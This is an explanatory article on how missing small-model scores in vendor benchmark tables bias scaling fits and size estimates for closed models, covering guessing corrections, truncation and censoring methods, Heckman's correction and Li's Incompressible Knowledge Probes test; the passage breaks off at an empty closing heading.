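# Missing small models in published AI benchmark tables, and what their absence does to scaling fits

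## What benchmark tables report and which models they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI researchers compare models by running them on the same benchmark. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, borrow a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have adopted the test as a shared basis for comparison.

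*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a typical benchmark with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the possible answers. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

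People usually measure a language model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the model then uses to compute its output. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calibrated a test of obscure facts on 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. All 93 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and count them. Developers of closed models almost always keep the number secret, as *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) points out.

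Many benchmark scores are vendor-published, meaning that a model's own developer reports them in a model card (the short document that accompanies a release), a technical report or a blog post. They usually appear in a table of models against benchmarks. Each developer chooses which benchmarks to include, so the tables overlap only partly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) draws on tables from five release reports, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and keeps only the benchmarks that at least two of the reports cite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 59 benchmarks into an index of model capability and relies on developer-reported scores for 14 of them, including MMLU.

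Most readers of these tables want to know which model is better. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, who were comfortable using scores to compare models but wary of basing decisions on them. A low score could rule out deployment, but a high one did not guarantee it.

Forecasters instead read the tables as a record of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale and estimates that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers would also like to predict a large training run's benchmark accuracy from small runs before paying for it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes how these predictions fail when the small models score near zero.

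Some readers use scores to estimate the size of a closed model. Nikolić writes that without the size, nobody can tell whether the model does well because of better methods, better data or more parameters, and that size also drives the cost of running it. Nikolić estimates size from how accurately a model predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, calibrated on 19 open-weight models. Li estimates it from a test of obscure facts. Using scores that vendors have already published would require no new testing, and Li tried four sets of them as a comparison: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA Diamond and the factual test SimpleQA.

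### Chance level and the correction for guessing

A benchmark's chance level is the average score a model would get by guessing at random. With four options per question it is 25%, the figure *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives for GPQA Diamond. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowered the chance level to 10%. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has no options. The model must produce a short factual answer, and a random answer is almost never right, so the chance level is about 0%.

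When questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average across questions of one divided by the number of options. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) calculates chance this way for real exam papers. Two small models, Mathstral and a version of Llama, scored 21.94% and 31.01% on the multiple-choice questions, neither significantly above chance.

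A score several points from chance can still be luck, and how many points depends on the length of the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and random guessing would average 25% but score anywhere from about 19% to 31% in nineteen runs out of twenty. MMLU's test portion has 14,079 questions, which narrows that range to less than one point either side of 25%. A score of 30% is therefore weak evidence of knowledge on GPQA Diamond and very strong evidence on MMLU.

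A near-chance score is either indistinguishable from guessing or only slightly above it. Hendrycks and colleagues published several when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on MMLU. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%.

Raw scores on tests with different chance levels are hard to compare, and a simple correction puts them on a common footing. Suppose that a model has the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest. If c is the chance level, its score s will be k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

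k = (s − c)/(1 − c)

which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect score. Take a model with 40% on a four-option test. The correction gives (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, or 20%. The same 40% becomes 33% on a ten-option test and stays at 40% on an open-answer one. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing comes out at zero before it adds them to its index. Where a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, it also rescales the top, so that the best attainable score counts as 100%.

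The assumption behind the formula is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will score 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%, even though the model cannot single out the correct answer to any question. Scores below chance become negative. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 21.6% on MMLU's social science questions, or −4.5% after correction. Dividing by 0.75 also increases the random error in every four-option score by a third. These faults are tolerable when comparing tests, but the correction can only adjust published scores, so it doesn't help with models that have none.

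### Fitting scores to size

A scaling fit is a line or curve through the scores of many models, plotted against the logarithm of their size or of the computing power that went into training them. On a logarithmic axis every tenfold increase covers the same distance, so models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters are evenly spaced. The simplest version is a straight line:

s = α · log₁₀(N) + β

Here N is the parameter count in billions, α is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in size, and β is the score at one billion parameters. In Li's fit to the 93 open-weight models, α is 15.9 percentage points, and Li's published estimates imply a β of about 24. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores.

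To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the equation backwards:

N = 10^((s − β)/α)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Li's test and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1%. The difference of 11.5 points corresponds to 0.72 of a tenfold step in size, or a factor of about 5.3 (10 to the power of 0.72). Li accordingly estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has roughly 890 billion parameters and GPT-5.5 roughly 4.7 trillion. These estimates are loose because the score is in an exponent, so an error of five points is enough to double or halve them. Li's 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The exponent also includes division by the slope α, so a line that is too steep or too flat distorts the size estimates, most of all for models far from the middle of the data, such as the largest closed models.

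A straight line cannot fit scores across the whole range of model sizes, because no score can exceed 100% and guessing keeps the weakest models near chance level. On MMLU, the three smaller GPT-3 models score at about chance and the largest scores far above it. The best-fitting line through these four points rises by about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size and predicts 22% for the smallest model, which is worse than guessing.

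For this reason many researchers fit an S-shaped curve, which is flat where the test is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again where the test is too easy. Ho and colleagues use one that runs from 0% to 100%, and note that on four-option tests the bottom would be at 25%. With the floor at chance, the curve is

s = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(log₁₀ N − m)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The number m is the model size at which the score is halfway between chance and perfect, and a sets the steepness. Van Adrichem and colleagues use a more flexible variant, the floored sigmoid, in which the score stays at a floor up to some size and then starts to rise.

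An S-curve can also be inverted to estimate a model's size N from its score. If p is the score after the correction for guessing, then log₁₀ N = m + (1/a) · ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0 the logarithm is undefined, so a reader can tell from a chance-level score only that the model is somewhere on the flat part of the curve, where a model ten times smaller would have scored the same.

Neither shape is guaranteed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They related task performance to pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and not directly to size, but the warning applies to size as well. Someone who fits a curve to a dozen published scores has usually assumed its shape, and the points at the low end are the ones that could show that the assumption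 is wrong.

### The missing models

Those low points are often unpublished. Li observes that vendors publish scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SimpleQA mostly for upper-mid-sized and frontier models, and that the smallest models, such as smollm2-135m and gemma-3-270m, are missing from the tables. Li's explanation is that these models score near random. If so, anyone who fits a curve to the tables is using a sample selected partly by the scores themselves.

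This is called sample selection, the process that determines which models have a published score and so enter the fit. Of the 93 open-weight models in Li's calibration, only 30 entered the comparison with GPQA Diamond and 10 the comparison with SimpleQA. Li offers no separate evidence that low scores caused the missing results, and a developer might have other reasons for not running a graduate-level science test on a model with 135 million parameters.

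Critics of AI benchmarks more often complain that developers leave out the tests on which their model does badly. *GardenBench* (2026) describes providers who publish favorable benchmark results and withhold weaker ones. A developer interviewed for *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) described competitors who report a model's score on an instruction-following test under the loose marking criteria and omit its score under the strict ones. In these cases the table includes the model but omits some of its scores. Developers do this to compare well with rivals, so scores can be missing for models of any size, including the largest.

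Not every omission hides a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, at a time when the strongest models exceed 90% and the test hardly separates them. Developers may also skip a test because of its cost or how they want to position a product. Both models are closed, so they would be left out of a fit against known model sizes anyway. But an open-weight developer who drops MMLU because it hardly separates the strongest models removes a point from the top of the curve.

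Picking the top scorer from a list causes another distortion, the winner's curse. Every score contains some luck, and the model in first place is likely to have had more than its share. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck*, estimated the effect by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models shared the lead with 79.2%, and the correction lowered that score by 0.9 points. That is enough to change which model leads, since the median rise in the benchmark's record during 2025 was 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The winner's curse occurs even when the table includes every model, and a longer test reduces it, but adding questions to GPQA Diamond, for example, would not supply scores for models that nobody has tested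 on it.

Researchers who want a trustworthy curve can respond to the missing small models in four ways. They can set the published tables aside, as Li does, and run one test under the same conditions on every model from the smallest to the largest. They can deliberately leave out near-chance scores, on the grounds that points on the flat part of a curve contain almost no information about how steeply it rises. They can keep the incomplete tables and use the benchmarks that models have in common to estimate the missing scores, with a statistical framework like that of Ho and colleagues. Or they can change the test, as van Adrichem and colleagues do, by giving models part of the solution as a hint until even the small ones score above zero.

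## How leaving out low scores changes a fitted line

Leaving out small models can barely change the slope of a fitted line, or it can tilt the line enough to triple the size estimate for a large closed model. The effect depends mostly on the true relation between score and size, and on whether scores are missing because the models are small or because they did badly. The difference is easiest to see in invented data, where the true answer is known.

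In a constructed example, the average score on an open-answer test is 30 + 15x, where x is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size in billions of parameters. The average is therefore 30% at 1 billion parameters, 45% at 10 billion, 60% at 100 billion and 75% at 1 trillion. Models of equal size differ in their data and training methods, so the example has two at each size, one 10 points above the average and one 10 points below. From the smallest size to the largest, the scores are 20 and 40, 35 and 55, 50 and 70, and 65 and 85.

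Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With all eight models, it recovers the true slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in size. The fitted line would put a closed model with a score of 90% at x = 4, or 10 trillion parameters, which is the right answer for an average model.

### Scores missing because of size alone

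Suppose the developers never run this test on models as small as 1 billion parameters, however well they would score. Both of the smallest models are then missing, but the line through the other six still has a slope of 15, and a score of 90% still corresponds to 10 trillion parameters.

The estimate does become less certain. The standard error of the slope, its typical error over repeated samples, is

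SE = τ / √(n · Var(x))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line (10 points in the example), n is the number of models, and Var(x) is the variance of their log sizes. Dropping the two smallest models raises the standard error of the slope from 3.2 to 5.0 points. Dropping the two 10-billion models instead would raise it only to 3.3, because points near the middle of the range have little effect on the slope's precision. Dropping the two smallest also makes the size estimate less precise. At 10 trillion parameters, one standard error in the height of the line corresponds to a factor of 3.8 in size with all eight models and 5.2 without the two smallest.

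The slope stays correct on average only if the true relation is a straight line. Otherwise, as Shalizi (2024) explains in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, the best-fitting slope depends on how the sizes are distributed. Li chose obscure facts partly for this reason. A company's founding year, for example, takes about 9 bits to store even if the model has already learned the plausible era, and Li expects the number of such facts a model stores to rise linearly with the logarithm of its size. Few benchmarks come with a similar argument for expecting a straight line.

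### A straight line through an S-shaped curve

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fits S-curves with a floor for guessing to scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. A second constructed example uses a curve of this kind for a four-option test:

score = 25 + 70/(1 + exp(−2(x − 1.5)))

The score rises from the chance level of 25% to a plateau of 95% and is halfway up at about 32 billion parameters. Nine hypothetical models that lie exactly on this curve, evenly spaced from 100 million to 1 trillion parameters (x = −1 to 3 in steps of 0.5), would score 25.5, 26.3, 28.3, 33.3, 43.8, 60.0, 76.2, 86.7 and 91.7%.

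A least-squares line through all nine models has a slope of 18.9 points per tenfold increase in size. If developers publish only scores above 40%, five models are left and the slope rises to 24.5. Because this example has no scatter, a 40% cut-off drops every model below about 7 billion parameters and no others. The slope changes by more than a quarter even though, as before, scores are missing because of size alone.

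Neither line is correct, and the one with more data is not always the better one:

| Score | True size | Line through the top five | Line through all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 billion | 33 billion | 25 billion |
| 80% | 141 billion | 219 billion | 286 billion |
| 90% | 606 billion | 561 billion | 963 billion |
| 94% | 4.1 trillion | 0.82 trillion | 1.6 trillion |

The line fitted to all the models is less accurate at 80% than the line fitted to the top five. The four small models are on the flat part of the curve and make the line's slope gentler. The line therefore falls below the curve in the upper middle of the range (71% at 100 billion parameters, where the true score is 76%) and overestimates the model size needed to reach 80%. The line fitted to the top five follows the steep part of the curve more closely.

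At 94% the order reverses. The curve has almost reached its ceiling there, so a model has to be enormous to gain the last point or two. The straight lines have no ceiling, so both greatly underestimate the size needed, the steeper one by more.

Adding the missing small models therefore doesn't fix a badly chosen curve shape. With the right shape, leaving them out would do no harm in this example, because the top five points lie exactly on the S-curve and fitting an S-curve to them would recover the whole curve. Real scores have scatter, though, so the low points help establish where the curve starts to bend.

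Shalizi illustrates the problem with data drawn from a square-root curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. The best straight line has a slope of 0.8 when the horizontal values run from 0 to 1, but only about 0.32 when they run from 2 to 3. Each line describes its own stretch of the curve reasonably well, but neither would be much use for extrapolating to the other stretch. Size estimates for the largest closed models often require that kind of extrapolation.

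### Scores missing because they are low

If developers don't publish scores below 38% for the eight models around the straight line, the table loses the 1-billion-parameter model with 20% and the 10-billion-parameter model with 35%. The higher-scoring models of the same sizes, with 40% and 55%, stay in the table. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a score is missing depends on the score itself.

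Leaving out the two low-scoring models lowers the slope from 15 to 11.1. A score of 90% now corresponds to about 29 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion. The slope did not change when two models were left out based on size alone.

The small models that remain are unusually good for their size, so they raise the left end of the line. At 1 trillion parameters even the weaker model scores well above the cutoff, so the right end stays about where it was. Size estimates from the flattened line are therefore too large above a score of about 70% and too small below it. For example, a score of 50% should correspond to 22 billion parameters, but the flattened line gives about 7 billion.

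With only two models per size the example is lumpy, but a standard formula gives the same picture for smoothly distributed scores. Greene, in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a textbook chapter on data of this kind, assumes that the scatter follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If μ is the true average at a given size and L is the cut-off, then the average of the published scores is

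μ + τ · λ, where λ = φ((L − μ)/τ) / (1 − Φ((L − μ)/τ))

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is large when most models score below the cut-off and close to zero when nearly all of them score above it.

With a scatter of 10 points and a cut-off of 38%, about 21% of the 1-billion-parameter models would get into the table, and their average score would be 43.7%, compared with 30% for all models of that size. At 10 billion parameters, 76% would get in, with an average of 49.1% instead of 45%. The cut-off would raise the average by only 0.4 points at 100 billion and by almost nothing at 1 trillion. Fitting a straight line to the published scores in effect leaves λ out of the equation, and the slope absorbs part of it.

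Under these assumptions, omitting scores below a cut-off always makes the relation among the published models flatter than the true one. Greene reports that, in practice, least-squares slopes from truncated samples are also usually too close to zero. Benchmark tables can break these assumptions, because developers also omit poor results for large models. In the example, omitting only the weaker score at each of 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters (50% and 65%) would raise the slope to 18.9, and a score of 90% would then correspond to only 1.7 trillion parameters.

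Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, make a similar point about training times. They trained small models to remember which value belongs to which item, and measured how the number of training steps grew with the number of items. Some runs did not learn the task within the training budget, so the fit covers only the successful ones. The typical successful run is at least as fast as the typical run overall, but they show that the fitted exponent can be too high or too low, depending on how the share of successful runs changes as the task gets harder.

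The direction of the bias depends on which models are missing. A reader who assumes that the published slope must be too flat is also assuming that most of the missing scores belong to weak small models.

### Why R² is a poor warning

Many people judge a scaling fit by its R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. Shalizi gives a formula for it when the line is correct. In the notation used here it is

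R² = α² · Var(x) / (α² · Var(x) + τ²)

where α is the slope. The formula contains the spread of the sizes, so R² falls when the range of sizes narrows, even if the relation and the scatter around it are exactly the same. As Var(x) approaches zero, so does R².

In the eight-model example, Var(x) is 1.25 and R² is 281/(281 + 100), or 74%. Without the two 1-billion models, Var(x) is 0.67 and R² falls to 150/(150 + 100), or 60%, even though the slope and the scatter around the line are the same. With the same slope and scatter but half the spread in log size, the R² of Li's fit would drop from 91% to about 72%. A difference in R² between that fit and one based on a table of mostly large models therefore doesn't by itself show that one test tracks size better than the other.

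A high R² also doesn't show that a fitted line is accurate. In the eight-model example, R² was 66% when low scores were missing, but only 60% for the sample with the correct slope. In the S-curve example, R² was 93% for the line through all nine points and 96% for the line through the top five, although their size estimates at 80% were too large by factors of 2.0 and 1.6, respectively. In Shalizi's square-root data, R² is 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77 for three samples from different stretches of the curve. It rises to 0.96 when the samples are combined, even though the straight line is not a good approximation on any particular part of the curve.

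Plotting the residuals against model size is more useful. When the line is fitted to all nine points of the S-curve, the pattern is obvious, with scores above the line for the smallest models, below it for the middle ones and above it again for the largest. With only the five largest models the pattern is weaker, and it would be easy to miss in data with real scatter. The plot does little to reveal a cut-off on scores, because the models that would stand out below the line are missing.

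### Truncation and censoring

Statisticians have had corrections for missing low values since the 1950s, and which one applies depends on what is known about the missing cases. In truncated data, the low-scoring models are absent altogether and their number is unknown. In censored data, the models and their sizes are known, but their scores are known only to be below some limit.

A benchmark table by itself is truncated, but a researcher can sometimes turn it into something closer to censored data. The smallest open-weight models are public, so the researcher can list them, look up their sizes and mark their scores as "below the cut-off".

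Both corrections use maximum likelihood, which chooses the line under which the observed data would have been most probable. If no scores are missing and the scatter is normal, each model contributes the height of the bell curve at its score s, φ((s − μ)/τ)/τ, where μ = β + αx is the height of the line at the model's size. The ordinary least-squares line maximizes the product of these terms.

Under truncation each term is divided by the probability that a model of that size gets into the table:

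φ((s − μ)/τ) / (τ · Φ((μ − L)/τ))

Under the true line in the example, a 1-billion-parameter model has a 21% chance of clearing the 38% cut-off. Given that the model's score was published, 40% is unsurprising, so the fitted line does not have to be higher to account for it.

Under censoring the published models keep their ordinary terms, and each unpublished model adds the probability of a score below the cut-off:

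Φ((L − μ)/τ)

On the true line, the probability of being missing is 79% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 24% for the 10-billion-parameter model. A line that is too high at the left end makes both absences improbable, so the method penalizes it.

Applied to the eight-model example with the correct cut-off, both methods repair most of the damage:

| Method | Slope | Size at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
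| True relation | 15 | 10 trillion |
| Least squares on the six published scores | 11.1 | 29 trillion |
| Truncated likelihood, cut-off 38% | 14.7 | 9.7 trillion |
| Censored likelihood, cut-off 38% | 14.1 | 13 trillion |
| Truncated likelihood, cut-off wrongly set at 30% | 11.8 | 22 trillion |

The truncated fit comes closer to the truth only by luck, since the standard error of its slope is at least 5 points, compared with about 3.5 for the censored fit, which also uses the sizes of the two missing models. The more worrying result is in the last row, where an eight-point error in the assumed cut-off brings back most of the bias. A reader couldn't detect this error from the six published scores, because all of them are above both the true and the assumed cut-off.

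Censored regression, which economists call the Tobit model, goes back to Tobin's *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (1958). According to Amemiya's *Tobit Models*, Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which cannot be negative, so the lower limit was known exactly. Households that bought nothing still appeared in the data, with a zero.

The correction can be large. Greene describes a study of how many hours married women worked in a year. In one sample of 2,798 women, 46% had worked. The least-squares estimate of the effect of having small children was −353 hours, and the Tobit estimate was −824. Greene warns that deleting everyone at the limit, here zero hours, doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces censoring with truncation.

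Leaving out a high-scoring model can also change a scaling fit. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how many pairings of items and values a language model can hold before its recall falls halfway to chance. One of their 12 models was still above that point at the longest list they tried, so they recorded its capacity as censored and left it out of the main fit. They then repeated the analysis with a summary of performance that they could calculate for every model. Leaving out the censored model lowered the exponent from 0.329 to 0.304, a small change, though only one model was removed.

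Greene also gives an example in which truncated data was enough to estimate the average for a whole population. In 1987 a newspaper described a survey of households with incomes of at least $100,000, a group it said made up only 2% of American households. Their average income was $142,000. Greene assumed that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve and used these three numbers to estimate an average of $25,554 for all households. The official figure was about $25,000.

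That calculation needed the cut-off, the share of households above it and the shape of the whole distribution. For benchmark scores, all three are usually missing. No developer announces a cut-off for publishing scores, and there is no reason to think that developers share one or apply it consistently. Nobody knows what share of models is unreported, particularly since developers can test small models they never release.

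Both likelihoods also assume that the scatter is normal and the same size everywhere, which is doubtful. Greene cautions that the Tobit estimate can be wrong even in very large samples if the scatter is not normal. Scores near the chance level cannot spread far below it, so on a multiple-choice test the scatter should be narrower and lopsided at the model sizes where scores are missing. Both likelihoods assume a straight line as well. Replacing it with an S-curve is mathematically simple, but the bend would then also have to be estimated from a handful of published scores.

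Treating a benchmark table as censored data also assumes that every missing score is low. If a developer skipped the test for another reason, such as cost, the Tobit model will still treat the missing score as low. For a capable small model, this would pull the left end of the line down and make the slope too steep.

### Heckman's correction

James Heckman's 1979 method uses one equation for whether a score is published and another for the score itself, so it doesn't need a fixed cut-off. Each equation has an unexplained part, and the bias in a least-squares fit depends on the correlation between the two. If models that are unusually good for their size are also unusually likely to have a published score, the correlation is positive and the fit is biased. If the correlation is zero, size alone decides which scores are published, which does no harm to the fit. A strict cut-off on the score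 is the extreme case, where the unexplained part of the score also determines publication.

Greene describes the procedure in two steps. First, the researcher takes all the models, published or not, uses characteristics such as size to estimate each one's probability of having a published score, and calculates a value of λ from that probability. The researcher then fits a line to the published scores with λ as an additional variable, so that the slope no longer includes the effect of λ.

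The correction is sometimes unnecessary. Greene applies it to the wages of 753 married women, of whom only 428 had a job and therefore a wage. The estimated increase in wages from an extra year of education was 10.7% with least squares and 10.9% after the correction, and the estimated correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The correction made almost no difference even though over 40% of the wages were missing, so the number of missing scores in a benchmark table doesn't measure the bias in a fit.

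Applied to benchmark scores, the method needs a list of the unpublished models and their characteristics, which a truncated table doesn't have. Even with such a list, it works well only if some characteristic affects publication but not the score. Otherwise λ is just another function of size, and the second step has trouble separating the effect of λ from that of size. For the six published models in the example, λ calculated from the true line has a correlation of −0.90 with log size, which alone would more than double the standard error of the slope.

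It is hard to think of a characteristic that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. A developer's habit of publishing complete tables would work if such developers were no better or worse than others at training models, but that is a lot to assume. A model's release date affects which benchmarks its developer reports, since older models came out before newer benchmarks existed, but newer models also tend to be better for their size. Scores on other benchmarks do not work either, because they help predict the missing score, which is why statistical models for whole score tables use them.

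Economists and other social scientists have run into the same problem. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of studies that used Heckman's correction, found serious mistakes in the vast majority, such as miscalculated values of λ. It adds that even a correction done properly can greatly inflate the standard errors when λ is closely related to the other variables. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) recommends checking how close that relationship is before choosing a method. When it is very close, the paper finds that ordinary least squares on the observed cases is the most robust of the simple options. For the eight models above, that means going back to the line with a slope of 11.1.

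## The case for testing every model identically across the full size range

Every correction for missing scores relies on guesses about the missing models, such as where the cut-off lies or why a score is absent. Testing those models would replace the guesses with data. Small open-weight models take little compute to run, so outsiders can produce many of the scores that developers never published.

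Li argues that a method for estimating size has to work at every size, including the small models that determine the low end of the fitted line. If a researcher picks the models before seeing any results and then publishes all the scores, a low score can't keep a model out of the fit, and nobody has to work out what developers would have reported.

The smallest models also have a disproportionate effect on the fit. Only six of the 93 open-weight models in Li's fit have fewer than a billion parameters. Removing them would cut n · Var(x), the quantity under the square root in the slope's standard error, by about a third, which would raise the standard error by about a fifth. It would also make it harder to see whether the line bends at the smallest sizes.

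A single tester also gives every model the same questions, instructions and marking. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a test of grade-school science, and found large differences for the same model. Meta's model card gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a score of 78.6%, while a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face gave it 60.2%. Both used the same name for the test and put 25 worked examples in the prompt. The 18-point difference is larger than the gain Li finds from a tenfold increase in size.

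### How Li's test works

Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), originally had 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. The questions form seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extremely obscure facts. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway, the third includes the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the fifth includes the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. One question in the hardest tier asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada).

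GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all of them easy, because a language model cannot write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database. A further 345 are about individual computer scientists, and for these the model being tested has to name the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li wrote the remaining 97 by hand or took them from earlier versions of the test.

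To sort the questions into tiers, Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size:

| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed |

A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly. If no landmark does, it goes into the seventh tier. If a smaller landmark gets it right and a larger one gets it wrong, Li drops the question.

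Some questions had no single right answer. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" could be about a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Li added details to many of these questions and replaced others. A later automated check flagged 89 more, mostly because two researchers or two places shared a name. Removing them left 1,311 questions, raised the R² of the fit from 0.900 to 0.910, and moved the estimates for leading closed models by less than 5%.

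A few bad questions probably remain. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, independently examined the first version of the test and flagged 131 questions. They counted a researcher's name as ambiguous if two people with at least 50 citations shared it, whereas Li's check only counts namesakes with at least 100. They also found kinds of ambiguity in the Wikidata questions that they could not detect automatically.

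Li gives every model the same instruction to answer directly and concisely, and uses another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to grade the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or refusal earns nothing. The first version deducted points for wrong answers, which led to a dispute over the size estimates. For questions about researchers, naming the right field without any correct supporting detail earns half a point. The overall score weights the seven tier scores equally.

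### Why the smallest models score above zero

With a single level of difficulty, a test can separate models only within a limited range of sizes. Tiers extend that range, as the results for four models show:

| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 48% | 23% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 12.5% |
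| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 98% | 79% | 26% | 7% | 6% | 3% | 13% | 33.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73 billion | 100% | 99% | 81% | 49% | 14% | 2% | 3% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | 1.6 trillion | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% | 77.3% |

If the test had only tier-six questions, the first three models would score between 1% and 3%, and nobody could tell them apart. The easy tiers separate SmolLM2-135M from Gemma 3 4B, and the middle tiers separate Gemma from Qwen. The last model is in "thinking" mode, so it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

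Scores within a tier follow a rough S-curve as models grow, and the steep part comes at a different size in each tier. The average of the seven curves is nearly a straight line. In order of difficulty, the tiers gain 7.2, 14.4, 27.5, 29.7, 22.4, 7.7 and 2.2 points per tenfold increase in size. These gains average 15.9 points, which is the slope of the overall fit.

The line is therefore straight partly because of the design. If most of the landmarks had been very large models, most of the questions would have been very obscure, and the curve would have stayed low for small models and then turned upward. The line can still work as a measuring scale, but its dependence on the design weakens any claim that a straight line describes how models accumulate knowledge in general.

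Small models also earn some points that don't look like knowledge. Gemma 3 270M scored 17%, 8% and 12% on the three hardest tiers, which supplied more than a third of its overall 14.3%. SmolLM2-360M scored 18% on the seventh tier, where GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Li attributes part of the scores on that tier to lucky or partly informed guesses. The half point for naming a researcher's field probably contributes, because the test uses only 14 fields and some are much more common than others. SmolLM2-360M's overall score of 28.4% gives an estimated size of about 2 billion parameters, five times its true size.

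### The fit and its errors

The 93 models in the calibration come from 19 developers. The fitted line predicts a score of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for 1 trillion.

An R² of 0.910 describes how well the line fits the models used to draw it, so Li also tested the line by leave-one-out cross-validation. Li removed each of the 93 models in turn, fitted the line to the other 92, and estimated the removed model's size from its score. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the estimates within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. Li's 90% range for a new model extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

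The size estimates are less accurate for the smallest models. Only three of the six models below 1 billion parameters are estimated to within a factor of two, and the estimates range from a quarter of the true size to five times it. The errors go in both directions and roughly cancel, so the six models together still constrain the fitted line, but a single small model would constrain it poorly.

The top of the size range has too few models. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2 models have a trillion parameters or more, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 extends the fitted line well beyond the data. Cross-validation is a weak test of such an estimate, because none of the models it leaves out is anywhere near that large.

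The large and small models also differ in design. Most of the largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, while the small ones are mostly dense models, which use all of them. The slope is 15.1 points for the dense models alone, 14.5 for the mixture-of-experts models alone, and 15.9 for the two together. The combined slope is steepest because the mixture-of-experts models are mostly large and score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

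Li considered using only the mixture-of-experts line for the leading closed models, which many people believe have this design. That would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters. But it was no better at recovering the known sizes of open mixture-of-experts models, with a median error of 1.58 against 1.52 for the combined line. The small models were useful here even though they were of a different type.

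### What Li left out

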